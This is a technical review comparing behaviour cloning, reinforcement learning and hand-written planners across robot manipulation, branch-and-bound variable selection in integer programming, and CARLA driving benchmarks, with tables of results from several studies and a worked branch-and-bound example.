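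*Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that clones have unused abilities. Its imitation-trained policies often reached for an object familiar from training when the instruction named another. The researchers left the policies' weights unchanged and adjusted their internal calculations to steer them towards a target position supplied from outside. On a real arm, the task score rose from 32% to 79%. The adjustments can only make existing movements more likely, so the policies must already have been able to produce the right ones. A person or another model still has to locate the target, which the clone often failed to do correctly.

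### The dispute over whether copying only memorises

Liu and colleagues were partly motivated by research on language models, where cloning is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks including a card game where the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. A short program can solve such puzzles, so the training answers, like a planner's demonstrations, are correct and free of detours. The cloned models did well under the training rules but badly when the rules changed, where models trained with RL did better.

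In one of its experiments, which resembles training on recoveries, the researchers added wrong attempts and a checker's comments to the examples, but the clones still failed under the new rules. The researchers concluded that the weakness lies in supervised training itself, not in the data. This conclusion probably goes too far for robots. A new rule in the card game makes some previously correct answers wrong, and corrections made under the old rule can't reveal that. When an object moves on a table, the task stays the same, and a recording of a recovery shows what to do.

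Later work also disputes the conclusion for language models. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) used the card game and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Clones trained on varied instructions and on worked-out reasoning, instead of bare answers, matched or beat reward-trained models under changed instructions and on harder puzzles. The study covers only these two tasks and two base models. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) also finds that supervised training can generalise as well as reinforcement learning, given enough data from a suitable source.

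Both replies suggest that choosing what to record from a teacher matters as much as choosing to copy it. MPLib's demonstrations contain only movements, the equivalent of bare answers. A planner could also record its target pose and current stage, and a clone could learn to predict these before it moves. The supervising model in *FailSafe* already does something similar by identifying the current stage and the type of error before proposing a correction.

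## Integer programming: copying a branching rule and moving to larger problems

The motion planner in the robot experiments was quick, but its recordings covered few situations. In integer programming, a hand-written rule called strong branching gives a good answer almost anywhere, but it is so slow that solvers use it sparingly. Cloning it saves time. Because strong branching is especially slow on large problems, researchers usually train the clone on small ones and then use it on larger ones, so the imposed shift is a change in problem size.

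### Branch-and-bound and strong branching

An integer program asks for the best whole-number values of some variables under linear constraints. Suppose a workshop makes x chairs, which earn 5 each, and y tables, which earn 8. Each piece takes one of the 6 available hours. A chair uses 5 boards and a table 9, and there are 45 boards:

maximise 5x + 8y, with x + y ≤ 6 and 5x + 9y ≤ 45

Branch-and-bound starts by ignoring the whole-number requirement. This relaxed problem is easy to solve, and its best plan is x = 2.25, y = 3.75, with a profit of 41.25. No whole-number plan can earn more than that. The solver then picks a variable with a fractional value, here y, and splits the problem in two:

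- With y ≤ 3, the best plan is x = 3, y = 3, which earns 39. It is a whole-number plan, so the solver keeps it as the best so far.
- With y ≥ 4, the relaxed problem gives x = 1.8, y = 4 and a profit of 41. A plan better than 39 may still exist here, so the solver splits on x.
- With x ≥ 2 there are too few boards. With x ≤ 1, the relaxed plan is x = 1, y = 4.44, earning 40.56, so the solver splits on y again.
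- With y ≤ 4 the profit is at most 37, which is worse than 39. With y ≥ 5 the best plan is five tables and no chairs. It earns 40 and is the optimum.

The search tree has seven nodes, counting the original problem. Splitting on x first leads to the same plan but takes nine nodes. The choice of variable affects only how long the search takes, so a clone's mistakes can't make the final answer wrong if the search finishes. They can still make the search much longer, because a useless split leaves two problems about as hard as the original.

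Strong branching tries every candidate split before choosing one. At the first node, splitting on x would lower the profit limits of the two halves to 41.11 and 39, while splitting on y would lower them to 41 and 39, so it chooses y. It solves two relaxed problems per candidate, so a node with 200 fractional variables requires solving 400 for one decision. SCIP, an open-source solver, by default uses strong branching on a variable only until it has enough observations of that variable, and then estimates the effect of a split from past ones.

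### A fast copy of a slow rule

In *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gasse, Ferroni and colleagues (2019) cloned strong branching with a network that takes each node's problem as a graph. The graph has a point for each variable and each constraint, and a link between each variable and every constraint that contains it. The network applies the same calculation to every variable, so it accepts problems of any size.

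They trained a separate clone for each of four kinds of problem, using the log-loss on 100,000 decisions from 10,000 small instances. In set covering, the task is to find the cheapest collection of sets that together contain every item. In combinatorial auctions, it is to choose the most valuable combination of bids without selling anything twice. Facility location involves choosing which sites to open and which customers each one serves, and independent set involves finding the largest group of points in a graph with no links between them. The smallest size of each problem below is the training size. Times are average seconds with a one-hour limit, and the tree sizes leave out instances that some methods failed to solve.

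| Problem and size | Teacher's time | SCIP default's time | Clone's time | SCIP default's tree | Clone's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering, 500 rows | 17.3 | 9.0 | 6.6 | 54 | 134 |
| 1,000 rows | 411 | 60 | 42 | 1,741 | 1,450 |
| 2,000 rows | 3,600 | 1,677 | 1,490 | 47,299 | 29,981 |
| Auctions, 500 bids | 4.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 10 | 70 |
| 1,000 bids | 87 | 17.4 | 10.3 | 689 | 657 |
| 1,500 bids | 1,813 | 136 | 114 | 5,511 | 5,169 |
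| Facilities, 100 customers | 30.4 | 26.6 | 22.1 | 22 | 107 |
| 200 customers | 214 | 156 | 121 | 142 | 339 |
| 400 customers | 743 | 632 | 563 | 110 | 338 |
| Independent set, 500 points | 23.6 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 20 | 43 |
| 1,000 points | 1,504 | 111 | 193 | 729 | 1,841 |
| 1,500 points | 3,600 | 2,046 | 2,024 | 2,675 | 2,997 |

It is more useful to compare a clone's time with another rule's on the same instances than with its own time on smaller ones, which would mostly measure how much harder the larger problems are. At the training size, the clone was 17% to 33% faster than SCIP's default rule. On all problem types except independent set, it was 22% to 41% faster at the middle size and 11% to 16% faster at the largest. The time limit hides part of the difference at the largest size, except on auctions, where both rules solved every instance and the clone's time saving still fell from 41%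 at the middle size to 16% at the largest.

The clone transferred to problems three or four times larger, but its advantage shrank. Gasse and colleagues found that its performance dropped on even larger instances, while a clone trained on medium-sized problems did well on them. This suggests the drop came from the size of the training problems rather than a fixed limit of the network.

The clone's speed is a separate benefit from its transfer to larger problems. On medium set covering, the teacher took roughly 2.4 seconds per node and the clone about 0.03. The clone built a tree more than eight times as large as the teacher's but finished in about a tenth of the time. SCIP's default branching rule also took about 0.03 seconds per node, so the clone was faster overall mainly because its tree was smaller.

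The speed benefit depends on hardware. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Branch*, ran a clone of this design with and without a graphics processor. On their largest set covering problems, the clone took 847 seconds with the graphics processor and 1,833 without it, while SCIP's default took 983. Without the graphics processor, the clone was slower than the default on the largest size of each of the four problems.

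Tree sizes can mislead in comparisons with strong branching because node counts leave out the work done in its trial splits. These splits sometimes reveal that a branch has no solution or allow the solver to tighten the problem. A learner can therefore reproduce the teacher's decisions and still get a larger tree, as Scavuzzo, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning to Branch with Tree MDPs*. SCIP's default rule benefits too, since it uses strong branching early on. Copying loss explains only part of the gap between the teacher's tree and the clone's, so solving time is the fairer measure for comparing the clone with either hand-written rule.

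### Giving each decision credit for its own branch

Rewarding small trees would match the solver's goal better than imitating a teacher does. Gasse and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning because an untrained policy builds enormous trees, so training is slowest when the policy is worst. It is also hard to tell from the final tree size which of thousands of decisions were bad.

Scavuzzo and colleagues give a reward of −1 for each node. The total reward is then the negative of the tree size, as *TreeDQN* (2023) also explains, so maximising it minimises the tree. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would count every node that the solver processes after a decision against that decision. In the workshop example, suppose the solver explores everything under y ≥ 4 before it turns to y ≤ 3. Five later nodes would count against the decision to split on x, although the node y ≤ 3 already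 existed and does not depend on that split.

Scavuzzo and colleagues charge it only for the four nodes below it. The direction in which training changes the policy is

∇J = E[ Σᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) · (sum of rewards at the descendants of node i) ]

where the outer sum runs over all nodes at which the policy chose a split. In a tree with thousands of nodes, this removes many irrelevant penalties from each decision.

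The formula requires that the size of a branch not depend on decisions made elsewhere. Normally it does, because a good solution found in one branch lets the solver discard parts of another. Depth-first search, which finishes one branch before starting the next, removes this dependence. So does giving the solver the optimal value at the start, but that requires solving every training problem beforehand. Scavuzzo and colleagues trained one policy with each method but tested both under SCIP's normal settings, so the solver also behaved differently in testing than in training.

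The table gives average solving times in seconds for the version that knew the optimal value during training. The clone and the reward-trained policy used the same kind of network.

| Problem | SCIP default | Clone | Reward-trained | SCIP default, larger | Clone, larger | Reward-trained, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auctions | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 27.4 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| Set covering | 5.8 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 12.6 | 8.0 | 14.6 |
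| Independent set | 13.2 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 167.4 | 85.7 | 86.1 |
| Facility location | 16.9 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 40.3 | 13.6 | 14.5 |
| Multiple knapsack | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 3.9 |

The clone was faster than the reward-trained policy on every problem except multiple knapsack, which packs valuable items into several limited containers. Its lead on auctions and set covering widened on larger problems, where the reward-trained policy's trees went from 1.7 to 2.3 times the size of the clone's on auctions and from 3.7 to 5.7 times on set covering. The two appear almost equal on independent set, but the averages leave out every instance that any method failed to finish. The reward-trained policy ran out of time in 16 of 200 runs there, and the clone in none.

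That result also differs from the earlier one on independent set. Gasse and colleagues' clone failed in 18 of 100 runs on graphs with 1,000 points and was slower than SCIP's default. The new clone used the same kind of network on graphs of the same sizes and took about half the default's time. Transfer on this problem seems to vary with the training run or the solver version.

For multiple knapsack, Scavuzzo and colleagues suggest that the problem is the teacher, strong branching. Branching on a variable often leaves the upper bound on profit unchanged, so strong branching has little basis for choosing between variables. *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (2026) calls such inherited weaknesses a common drawback of imitation and presents reinforcement learning as a way to avoid them. But later results complicate the explanation that the teacher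 is at fault.

### Stronger reward-trained policies

Strang, Alès and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound*, treat the whole search tree, rather than each node, as the state, which lets them update their estimates correctly over several successive splits. Their policy, DQN-BBMDP, predicts how many nodes each split would lead to and chooses the split with the fewest. It almost matched the clone's average time at the training size but took nearly twice as long on larger problems.

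They think the main reason is that it has to predict tree sizes far larger than those seen in training. On set covering, for example, its trees averaged 152 nodes at the training size and 5,651 on the larger instances. A clone only has to identify the variable that strong branching would choose, which may be a similar task in small and large problems. It doesn't have to predict whether a branch will contain 100 nodes or 10,000.

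A month later, *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (Strang, Alès et al., 2025) introduced PlanB&B, which adapts MuZero, a reinforcement learning algorithm that plans inside a learned model. The model learns to predict whether each half of a split will need splitting again and how large its branch will become. During training, PlanB&B tries out sequences of splits in this model and moves the policy towards those with small predicted trees. The policy therefore gets guidance at each node, not only from the size of finished trees. In the main tests, the policy chooses splits without planning, because planning takes time.

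At the training size, PlanB&B's average time was about 14% below the clone's, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. On larger problems the order reversed:

| Larger problems, seconds | Strong branching | SCIP default | Clone | Clone, depth-first | PlanB&B, depth-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 398 | 48.4 | 23.1 | 22.5 | 46.2 |
| Auctions | 255 | 14.8 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| Independent set | 2,172 | 90.0 | 38.6 | 51.9 | 41.1 |
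| Multiple knapsack | 12.5 | 22.1 | 43.5 | 130.8 | 51.2 |

PlanB&B ran with depth-first search, which can waste effort in poor branches before the solver finds the optimum. When the clone was also restricted to depth-first search, PlanB&B was faster on three of the four problems. Strang and colleagues conclude that depth-first search limits PlanB&B on larger problems. That is plausible for independent set and knapsack, but it can't explain the result on set covering, where depth-first search did not slow the clone and PlanB&B still took twice as long. The comparison does not include PlanB&B under SCIP's normal search order, which would show how much the restriction slows it.

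On larger knapsack problems, strong branching, the clone's teacher, was the fastest method and built the smallest trees, so bad choices by the teacher don't seem to explain why the clone did badly there. The teacher may succeed because of the extra work it does in the trial splits, and a clone could copy every choice without getting that benefit.

PlanB&B can also plan while solving. On larger independent set problems, planning reduced the size of its search trees by up to half, and with nine simulated steps per decision its solving time matched the clone's. Its agreement with strong branching stayed slightly below the clone's, so closer imitation of that rule does not explain these results.

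### Mixed training and direct search for a rule

*SORREL* (2024) combines imitation with a reward. It first applies offline reinforcement learning to demonstrations from an imperfect hand-written rule, then imitates the best of its own past decisions. Hou and colleagues tested it against the clone, running both on a graphics processor. On the largest instances, SORREL was slower on set covering and facility location, about equal on auctions and 23% faster on independent set. On independent set it solved 21 of 80 instances, more than the clone's 15 but fewer than the 27 solved by SCIP's default.

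LLM4Branch, Hou and colleagues' own method, learns without a teacher. A language model writes short programs that score the candidate variables, and an optimiser tunes the numbers in them to reduce tree size on eight training instances of each kind of problem. The method's goal is the same as in reinforcement learning with a reward for small trees, although it isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense. On the largest independent set problems, the resulting program solved 39 of 80 instances without a graphics processor. On small instances, it chose the same variable as strong branching 25% of the time, compared with 49% for the clone.

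Repeating the search to maximize agreement with strong branching raised agreement from 25% to 39% on small independent set problems, but it also raised solving time from 10.9 to 45.2 seconds. On set covering, agreement rose from 50% to 54% and solving time from 3.2 to 3.9 seconds. Because the form of the program and the search procedure stayed the same, this comparison isolates the effect of the training goal better than comparisons between different networks do. However, it covers only problems of the training size and programs too simple to copy strong branching well. The neural clone agreed with strong branching more often than either program and needed 13.6 seconds on independent set.

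### The newest clone and the state of the comparison

Imitation has also improved. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence-Structured Decision Learning for Branch-and-Bound in Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, trained Seq-BnB to use a record of the search so far to choose both the variable to split and the node to explore next. They used DAgger, with strong branching labelling the variable choices in situations that Seq-BnB itself created. The labels for node choices came from a teacher with access to the optimal solution.

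At the training size, replacing the DAgger data with the same amount of ordinary demonstrations raised solving times by 36% to 91%. Self-induced shift therefore matters even when a teacher can advise at every node. Without DAgger, Seq-BnB was slower than a clone of Gasse and colleagues' design that used a hand-written rule to choose nodes. Learning to choose nodes as well seems to have given Seq-BnB more chances to reach unfamiliar situations.

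On larger problems, Seq-BnB built smaller trees than the older clone on all four kinds of problem but was faster on only two, because its network takes longer to make each decision. In the same tests, Retro, a reward-trained policy from 2022, took 514 seconds on set covering, compared with 29 for the older clone. *ReviBranch* (2025) improves on Retro, but on hard set covering it saves only about 6% of the linear-programming work.

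No study has compared Seq-BnB, PlanB&B, SORREL and LLM4Branch on the same larger instances. Most studies of these methods include a clone of Gasse and colleagues' design, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows each method's time on larger problems divided by that clone's time in the same study, so values below 1 mean the method was faster.

| Method | What it learns from | Set covering | Auctions | Independent set |
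|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scavuzzo and colleagues | Reward | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| DQN-BBMDP | Reward | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| PlanB&B | Reward | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| SORREL | Demonstrations and reward | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| LLM4Branch | Tree sizes | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Seq-BnB | Strong branching, with DAgger | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

None of the newer methods is clearly faster on all three problems. The 2019 design is still hard to beat on larger instances, particularly on set covering. The rows can't be ranked against each other, because "larger" means different things in different studies. The clone's average time on set covering was 8 seconds in one study and 847 in another. In the studies with the hardest instances, the one-hour limit also pulls the ratios towards 1. The row for LLM4Branch compares a program on an ordinary processor with a clone on a graphics processor. When both ran on an ordinary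 processor, LLM4Branch took about half as long as the clone on set covering and independent set, but 7% longer on auctions.

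## Simulated driving: rule-based, copied and reward-trained planners compared

Researchers mostly compare driving policies in simulators because a poor driving decision can end in a collision, whereas a clone's mistakes in integer programming only make solving slower. A hand-written planner, clones of it and several reward-trained planners have all driven the same routes in one such simulator, CARLA.

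### CARLA, its driving score and PDM-Lite

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with artificial towns, numbered from Town01, that have traffic, pedestrians and adjustable weather. A planner must follow a given route through staged hazards, such as a parked car that pulls out or a driver who runs a red light. The usual measure is the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the factor for running a red light is 0.7, so a car that finishes its route but runs two red lights scores 100 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 49.

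Because the factors multiply, even a fairly good planner scores close to zero on a long route. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) simulated a planner that meets 90 hazards in a row and handles 84% of them. With a typical factor of 0.65 for each failure, its average score was 0.6 out of 100. Scores on short and long routes are therefore not comparable, and a lower score on a longer benchmark doesn't show that the planner is fragile.

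PDM-Lite is the strongest hand-written planner for CARLA's newer hazards. It sets a target speed by rules, predicts the short-term movements of nearby cars and pedestrians, and checks for collisions. Like most planners in this section, it gets exact positions from the simulator as privileged information. But it also reads the benchmark's own settings, including the next hazard's type and parameters, and applies special rules to some types. No sensor could supply this information. Jaeger and colleagues therefore regard PDM-Lite mainly as a way to label data for clones.

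### The first test in a new town

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, introduced the simulator and compared three systems that drove from camera images. In the first, a neural network labelled the road and obstacles in the image and hand-written rules planned from the labels. The second learned by imitation from 14 hours of human driving. The third learned by reinforcement learning over 10 million steps, about 12 days of driving. All three used one town and four kinds of weather for training and tuning. On the hardest task, reaching a destination through traffic, they succeeded in the following share of attempts:

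| Conditions | Rule-based system | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 77% | 83% | 7% |
| New weather | 89% | 82% | 2% |
| New town | 24% | 38% | 2% |
| New town and weather | 44% | 42% | 4% |

New weather made little difference to the two better systems, but a new town more than halved their success, even though its routes were less than half as long. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute this to training that covered several kinds of weather but only one town. In the new town, success fell proportionally more for the rule-based system (69%) than for the imitation system (54%), but the rules may not have been the cause, because they lacked the input they needed when the vision network couldn't find the road. Later studies avoid this problem by giving planners exact positions.

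The reinforcement learning system hardly worked even in training conditions, so its relative drop means little. It was trained without image augmentation or dropout, two standard ways to reduce overfitting, and the simulator was so slow that Dosovitskiy and colleagues could do little tuning. The result shows how hard it was to train a driver on reward in 2017, and later reward-trained planners did far better.

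### Roach: a reward-trained teacher

CARLA includes a hand-coded driver, the Autopilot, which researchers often used as the teacher for camera-based clones. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with Roach, a policy they trained with PPO for 10 million steps. Roach's input is a top-down map of its surroundings, drawn from the simulator's exact data.

On 76 routes in six towns, Roach had a driving score of 85 and the Autopilot 78. The Autopilot finished slightly more routes without a collision or getting stuck (75% against 72%), but this difference is well within the variation between runs. Roach scored higher mostly because the Autopilot drove so cautiously that it often missed the green light and then ran the red one.

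In dense traffic, the Autopilot's success rate was 95% in Town01 and 83% in Town02, and Roach's was 91% and 83%. Roach had trained in Town02 and the Autopilot's rules used no training data, so both did worse there because the town is harder in dense traffic, not because it was new to them. A clone that trains in Town01 and scores about ten points lower in Town02 may therefore have lost all of those points to the same difficulty.

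For Roach's camera-based students, Town02 really was new. Zhang and colleagues trained them in Town01 with DAgger and then tested them in Town02 with new weather and moderate traffic:

| What the student learned from | Student's driving score | Teacher's driving score |
|---|---|---|
| The Autopilot's actions | 43 | 79 |
| Roach's actions | 66 | 96 |
| Roach's action probabilities | 79 | 96 |
| Roach's action probabilities and internal features | 88 | 96 |

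Changing the teacher from Autopilot to Roach, with the same kind of imitation, raised the student's score by 23 points. The teachers' scores differ by 17 points, so most of the gain could reflect Roach's better driving. The remaining 6 points come from a smaller gap between student and teacher. Some of the Autopilot student's trouble came from a rendering fault that made puddles look wrong. The student kept stopping at the reflections, but Roach's students did so much less often.

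The further 22 points came from information that a hand-written controller doesn't normally provide. Roach's action probabilities show how close the decision was, and its internal features show how it represented the scene. The student in the last row also had a slightly different network, which took the navigation command as input. A reward-trained teacher can thus help a clone by driving better and by providing more information to copy.

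### CaRL and the Longest6 v2 ranking

Roach's reward still depended on hand-written rules, which calculated a desired speed, position and direction at every step. Roach earned more reward for staying close to these values. Jaeger and colleagues compare this to imitation and argue that the quality of the rules can limit the policy. The reward also had loopholes, one of which sometimes led the policy to wait at green lights.

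They replaced it in CaRL with a reward for progress along the route:

reward = percentage of the route completed in this step × soft penalties − T

Each soft penalty, such as the one for speeding, is a factor between 0 and 1. A serious infraction ends the episode, and T is 1 if the infraction was a collision or running a red light, and 0 otherwise. A perfect drive earns 100 in total, and standing still earns nothing. The reward closely follows the driving score, so CaRL is trained on almost exactly what the benchmark measures.

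The simpler reward gives an untrained policy less guidance. With batches of 256 steps, PPO reached a driving score of 34 using Roach's reward and 21 using the simpler one. With batches of 1,024 steps, it scored 38 using the simpler reward but 2 using Roach's, because training with Roach's reward settled on a policy that barely drove. Large batches let many simulators run in parallel, so Jaeger and colleagues could train CaRL on 300 million steps in a week with eight GPUs. CaRL then scored 64, up from 31 after 10 million steps.

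These scores are from Longest6 v2, a benchmark with 36 routes in Town01 to Town06 and seven types of hazard. Each route is one to two kilometres long. PlanT in the table is a clone of PDM-Lite.

| Planner | Source of its behaviour | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% |
| CaRL | Reward | 64 | 82% |
| PlanT | Copying PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% |
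| Roach | Reward | 22 | 77% |
| Think2Drive | Reward, practising in a learned model of CARLA | 7 | 39% |

Jaeger and colleagues trained all four learned planners themselves. They used the original settings for Roach, although they had found that better PPO settings raised its score by 11 points. Think2Drive's code is not public, so its score of 7 comes from a reconstruction. Think2Drive's published score is 91.85 on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 150-metre routes. The lower score may therefore be due as much to longer routes or an imperfect reconstruction as to the method.

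CaRL and PlanT have similar scores but different weaknesses. PlanT nearly always reaches the end of its route, while CaRL hits fewer cars and pedestrians but often misses its highway exit. This is partly because Jaeger and colleagues gave CaRL its planned route only at junctions. When it was given the whole route, it changed lanes wherever the route did, even into other cars. Withholding the route elsewhere reduced collisions but led to more wrong turns.

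PDM-Lite leads partly because it has extra information about the hazards. It also drives more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h compared with CaRL's 16.4. This may help it avoid collisions, but it loses points for failing to keep up a minimum speed.

### How a clone can outscore its teacher

In November 2025, a better clone of PDM-Lite outscored CaRL. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) extended PlanT's view to 100 metres ahead, added pedestrians, traffic lights, stop signs and the road layout to its inputs, and separated path planning from speed planning. Training on about 500,000 samples of PDM-Lite's driving took six hours on two graphics processors. PlanT 2.0 scored 74.7 on Longest6 v2, almost 11 points more than CaRL and 1.7 more than PDM-Lite.

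The theory doesn't rule out a clone outperforming its teacher, although Zhang and colleagues wrote that this was impossible. Bounds such as cost(teacher) + εT² only limit how much worse the clone can be, and it could do better in several ways.

Gerstenecker and colleagues kept only the samples in which PDM-Lite had driven successfully. In an invented example, a planner goes first at half of all junctions, waits at the other half, and crashes in a fifth of the cases where it goes first. Removing the crashes leaves four drives in which it goes first for every five in which it waits, so a clone trained on them will be more careful than its teacher and wait slightly more often.

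The teacher, PDM-Lite, sometimes hurried across a junction before an emergency vehicle that had no right of way, so they also added rules to stop this. The planner that produced the data therefore differed slightly from the one that scored 73. To counter self-induced shift, they added samples in which the car was slightly out of position and had to return to its path. This would keep the clone's copying errors small but wouldn't by itself make it outperform its teacher.

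Lastly, the driving score does not measure similarity to PDM-Lite. PDM-Lite loses points for driving slowly, so a clone that copied it inaccurately and drove a little faster could gain points. No experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

The lead is also uncertain because PlanT 2.0's score varied by about 1.1 points between training runs, and Gerstenecker and colleagues took PDM-Lite's score from Jaeger and colleagues instead of measuring it again. For *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025), Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues ran all three planners in the same evaluation software. On several sets of routes combined, PlanT 2.0 scored 75.1, CaRL 74.4 and PDM-Lite 72.0. In familiar towns, the clone and the reward-trained planner can both roughly match the hand-written one, even though only the hand-written one is given information about the coming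 hazard.

A camera-based clone lacks much of PDM-Lite's privileged information. In *RoG-DAgger* (2026), the teacher therefore uses only information within the student's field of view. This restricted teacher drives worse than PDM-Lite, but further training with it raised the Longest6 v2 score of SimLingo, a camera-based driving model, from 22 to 45. SimLingo also received corrections in states it had reached itself, so the restriction on the teacher may explain only part of the gain.

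### Leaving Town13 out of training

None of the Longest6 v2 scores measures robustness to a new town, because the benchmark allows planners to train in the towns where they are tested. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested this separately on 20 routes in Town13. The routes average 12.4 km and include 36 types of hazard. To limit the effect of multiplying so many penalties, they used a normalised driving score:

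| Planner | Normalised score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 61.55 | 92% |
| PlanT 2.0, trained with Town13 | 28.6 | 91% |
| PlanT 2.0, trained without Town13 | 13.4 | 83% |

This experiment changes the training data but not the test, so one score for PDM-Lite is enough. Leaving out Town13 cut PlanT 2.0's score by 53%. But PlanT 2.0 was already 33 points behind its teacher, PDM-Lite, with Town13 in its training data, and leaving the town out added another 15. Most of the gap therefore exists without any change of town. PDM-Lite's information about each hazard may explain some of those 33 points, since Town13 has many more types of hazard than Longest6 v2.

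The 53% loss reflects less varied training data as well as an unfamiliar town. Almost 40% of the original data came from Town13, and Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced it with repeated samples from the other towns. They could have separated the two effects by removing the same amount of data from other towns while keeping Town13. TF++, a clone that uses a camera and laser sensors, lost a similar share when its training data excluded Town13, falling from 4.94 to 2.12. Both clones did far worse on these routes than on shorter benchmarks.

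Gerstenecker and colleagues also altered scenes by hand and found that PlanT 2.0 relied on cues that came from the rigid behaviour of its teacher, PDM-Lite. PlanT 2.0 can therefore match PDM-Lite's score on familiar routes without having learned when PDM-Lite's manoeuvres are appropriate.

### Reward-trained planners in unfamiliar towns

No one seems to have run the same Town13 test on a reward-trained planner. Jaeger and colleagues state that they did not investigate new towns, and Zhang and colleagues tested Roach only in towns where it had been trained.

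Atasever and colleagues separately tested the planners on ten types of hazard from CARLA's official development routes, which, according to Jaeger and colleagues, are in Town12. CaRL had trained for the seven types in Longest6 v2, so the town and some of the hazards were probably new to it. PDM-Lite scored 53.1, PlanT 2.0 53.0 and CaRL 42.8. These scores were lower than the combined route scores by 19 points for PDM-Lite, 22 for PlanT 2.0 and 32 for CaRL. PDM-Lite's drop suggests that the hazard tests are harder for all three planners, and CaRL's additional drop may come from unfamiliarity. The results don't show that cloning transfers better, because PlanT 2.0 had trained on a wider range of hazards than CaRL.

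Other researchers have tested reward-trained policies in held-out towns without comparing them with a clone. In *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) trained camera-based agents in Town05 and Town06. Their best method completed 36.6% of attempts in Town03 and 85.6% in Town04, on empty roads with constant weather, so the result can depend heavily on which town is held out. The method added two tasks to training, predicting the content of future images and hiding which town an image came from, and it performed better with both tasks than with either alone.

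*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) trained its agents only in Town02, and they did much worse elsewhere. Across four new towns, the three methods averaged success rates of 14.3%, 6.8% and 5.8%. The method with the lowest success rate was the safest by collision speed, averaging 4.9 km/h compared with about 11 km/h for the others. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), most reinforcement learning studies in CARLA use only a few towns, mainly Town01 and Town02. Those two towns have simple layouts, so poor transfer to highways and multi-level roads is unsurprising.

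GIGAFLOW, which Jaeger and colleagues discuss, is the best evidence that reward training can produce a planner that works on new maps. Its policy trained in a fast simulator on maps from CARLA, controlling all the vehicles at once. It then scored 93.8 on nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real cities, where the best rule-based planner scored 92.1. However, GIGAFLOW needed a trillion samples of experience, and its users have to adjust the weights of several driving goals before a test. The comparison also didn't include a clone trained on the same maps.

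Jaeger and colleagues used nuPlan for a different change of conditions. Its other cars can either replay their recorded movements or react to the planner under test. The scores were:

| Planner | Training or design | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | −1% |
| CaRL | Reward | 91.3 | 90.6 | −1% |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.6 | 82.7 | −8% |
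| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.6 | 76.1 | −10% |

This is one of the few tests of a changed condition that includes all three approaches. The two imitation planners learned from recorded human driving, in which the other cars could not respond to them, while CaRL trained by driving in the simulator. The result favours reward training, but neither imitation planner learned from PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner. PDM-Closed may also have had an advantage, because the reacting cars follow the same driver model that its rules are built on.

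### PlanRL and a new clone of the Autopilot

By June 2026 reward-trained planners were again using more hand-written parts. In *PlanRL* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the learned policy chooses only an acceleration and how far to move sideways from the route. Fixed formulas turn these into a smooth path for the next second and reduce any sideways move the car could not make. The policy therefore doesn't have to learn how to steer round every shape of bend.

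Lim and colleagues trained PlanRL for 10 million steps in Town01 to Town06 and tested it in the same towns. The driving scores were:

| Planner | Routes in all six towns | Town01, dense traffic | Town02, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 72 | 81 | 67 |
| Roach | 75 | 84 | 80 |
| Roach with an emergency-brake rule | 79 | 92 | 82 |
| CaRL | 58 | 62 | 40 |
| PlanRL | 80 | 95 | 88 |
| PlanRL with the same rule | 81 | 95 | 90 |

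PlanRL's driving score is 8 to 21 points higher than the Autopilot's, but it completes only 1 to 6 percentage points more routes without a serious failure. As in the original Roach experiment, much of the difference comes from traffic lights. Adding one hand-written braking rule improved Roach's score in all three tests and brought it close to PlanRL's on the routes in all six towns.

CaRL's low scores may not mean that reward training made it fragile. Lim and colleagues used its released version, which had learned to drive a different car in a different version of CARLA, and they note that the comparison is not fully fair. Measuring the effect of that change would also require running CaRL on these routes with its original car and simulator. They did not test PDM-Lite or its clones.

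*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes a small clone of the Autopilot that learned from only 3.3 hours of driving in Town01 and Town02. It takes in camera images, laser sensor readings, the car's own motion and a list of points along the lane ahead. Kieto watched it drive for hours without a collision, including on new routes, and saw it drive in an unfamiliar town and return to the road after large deviations.

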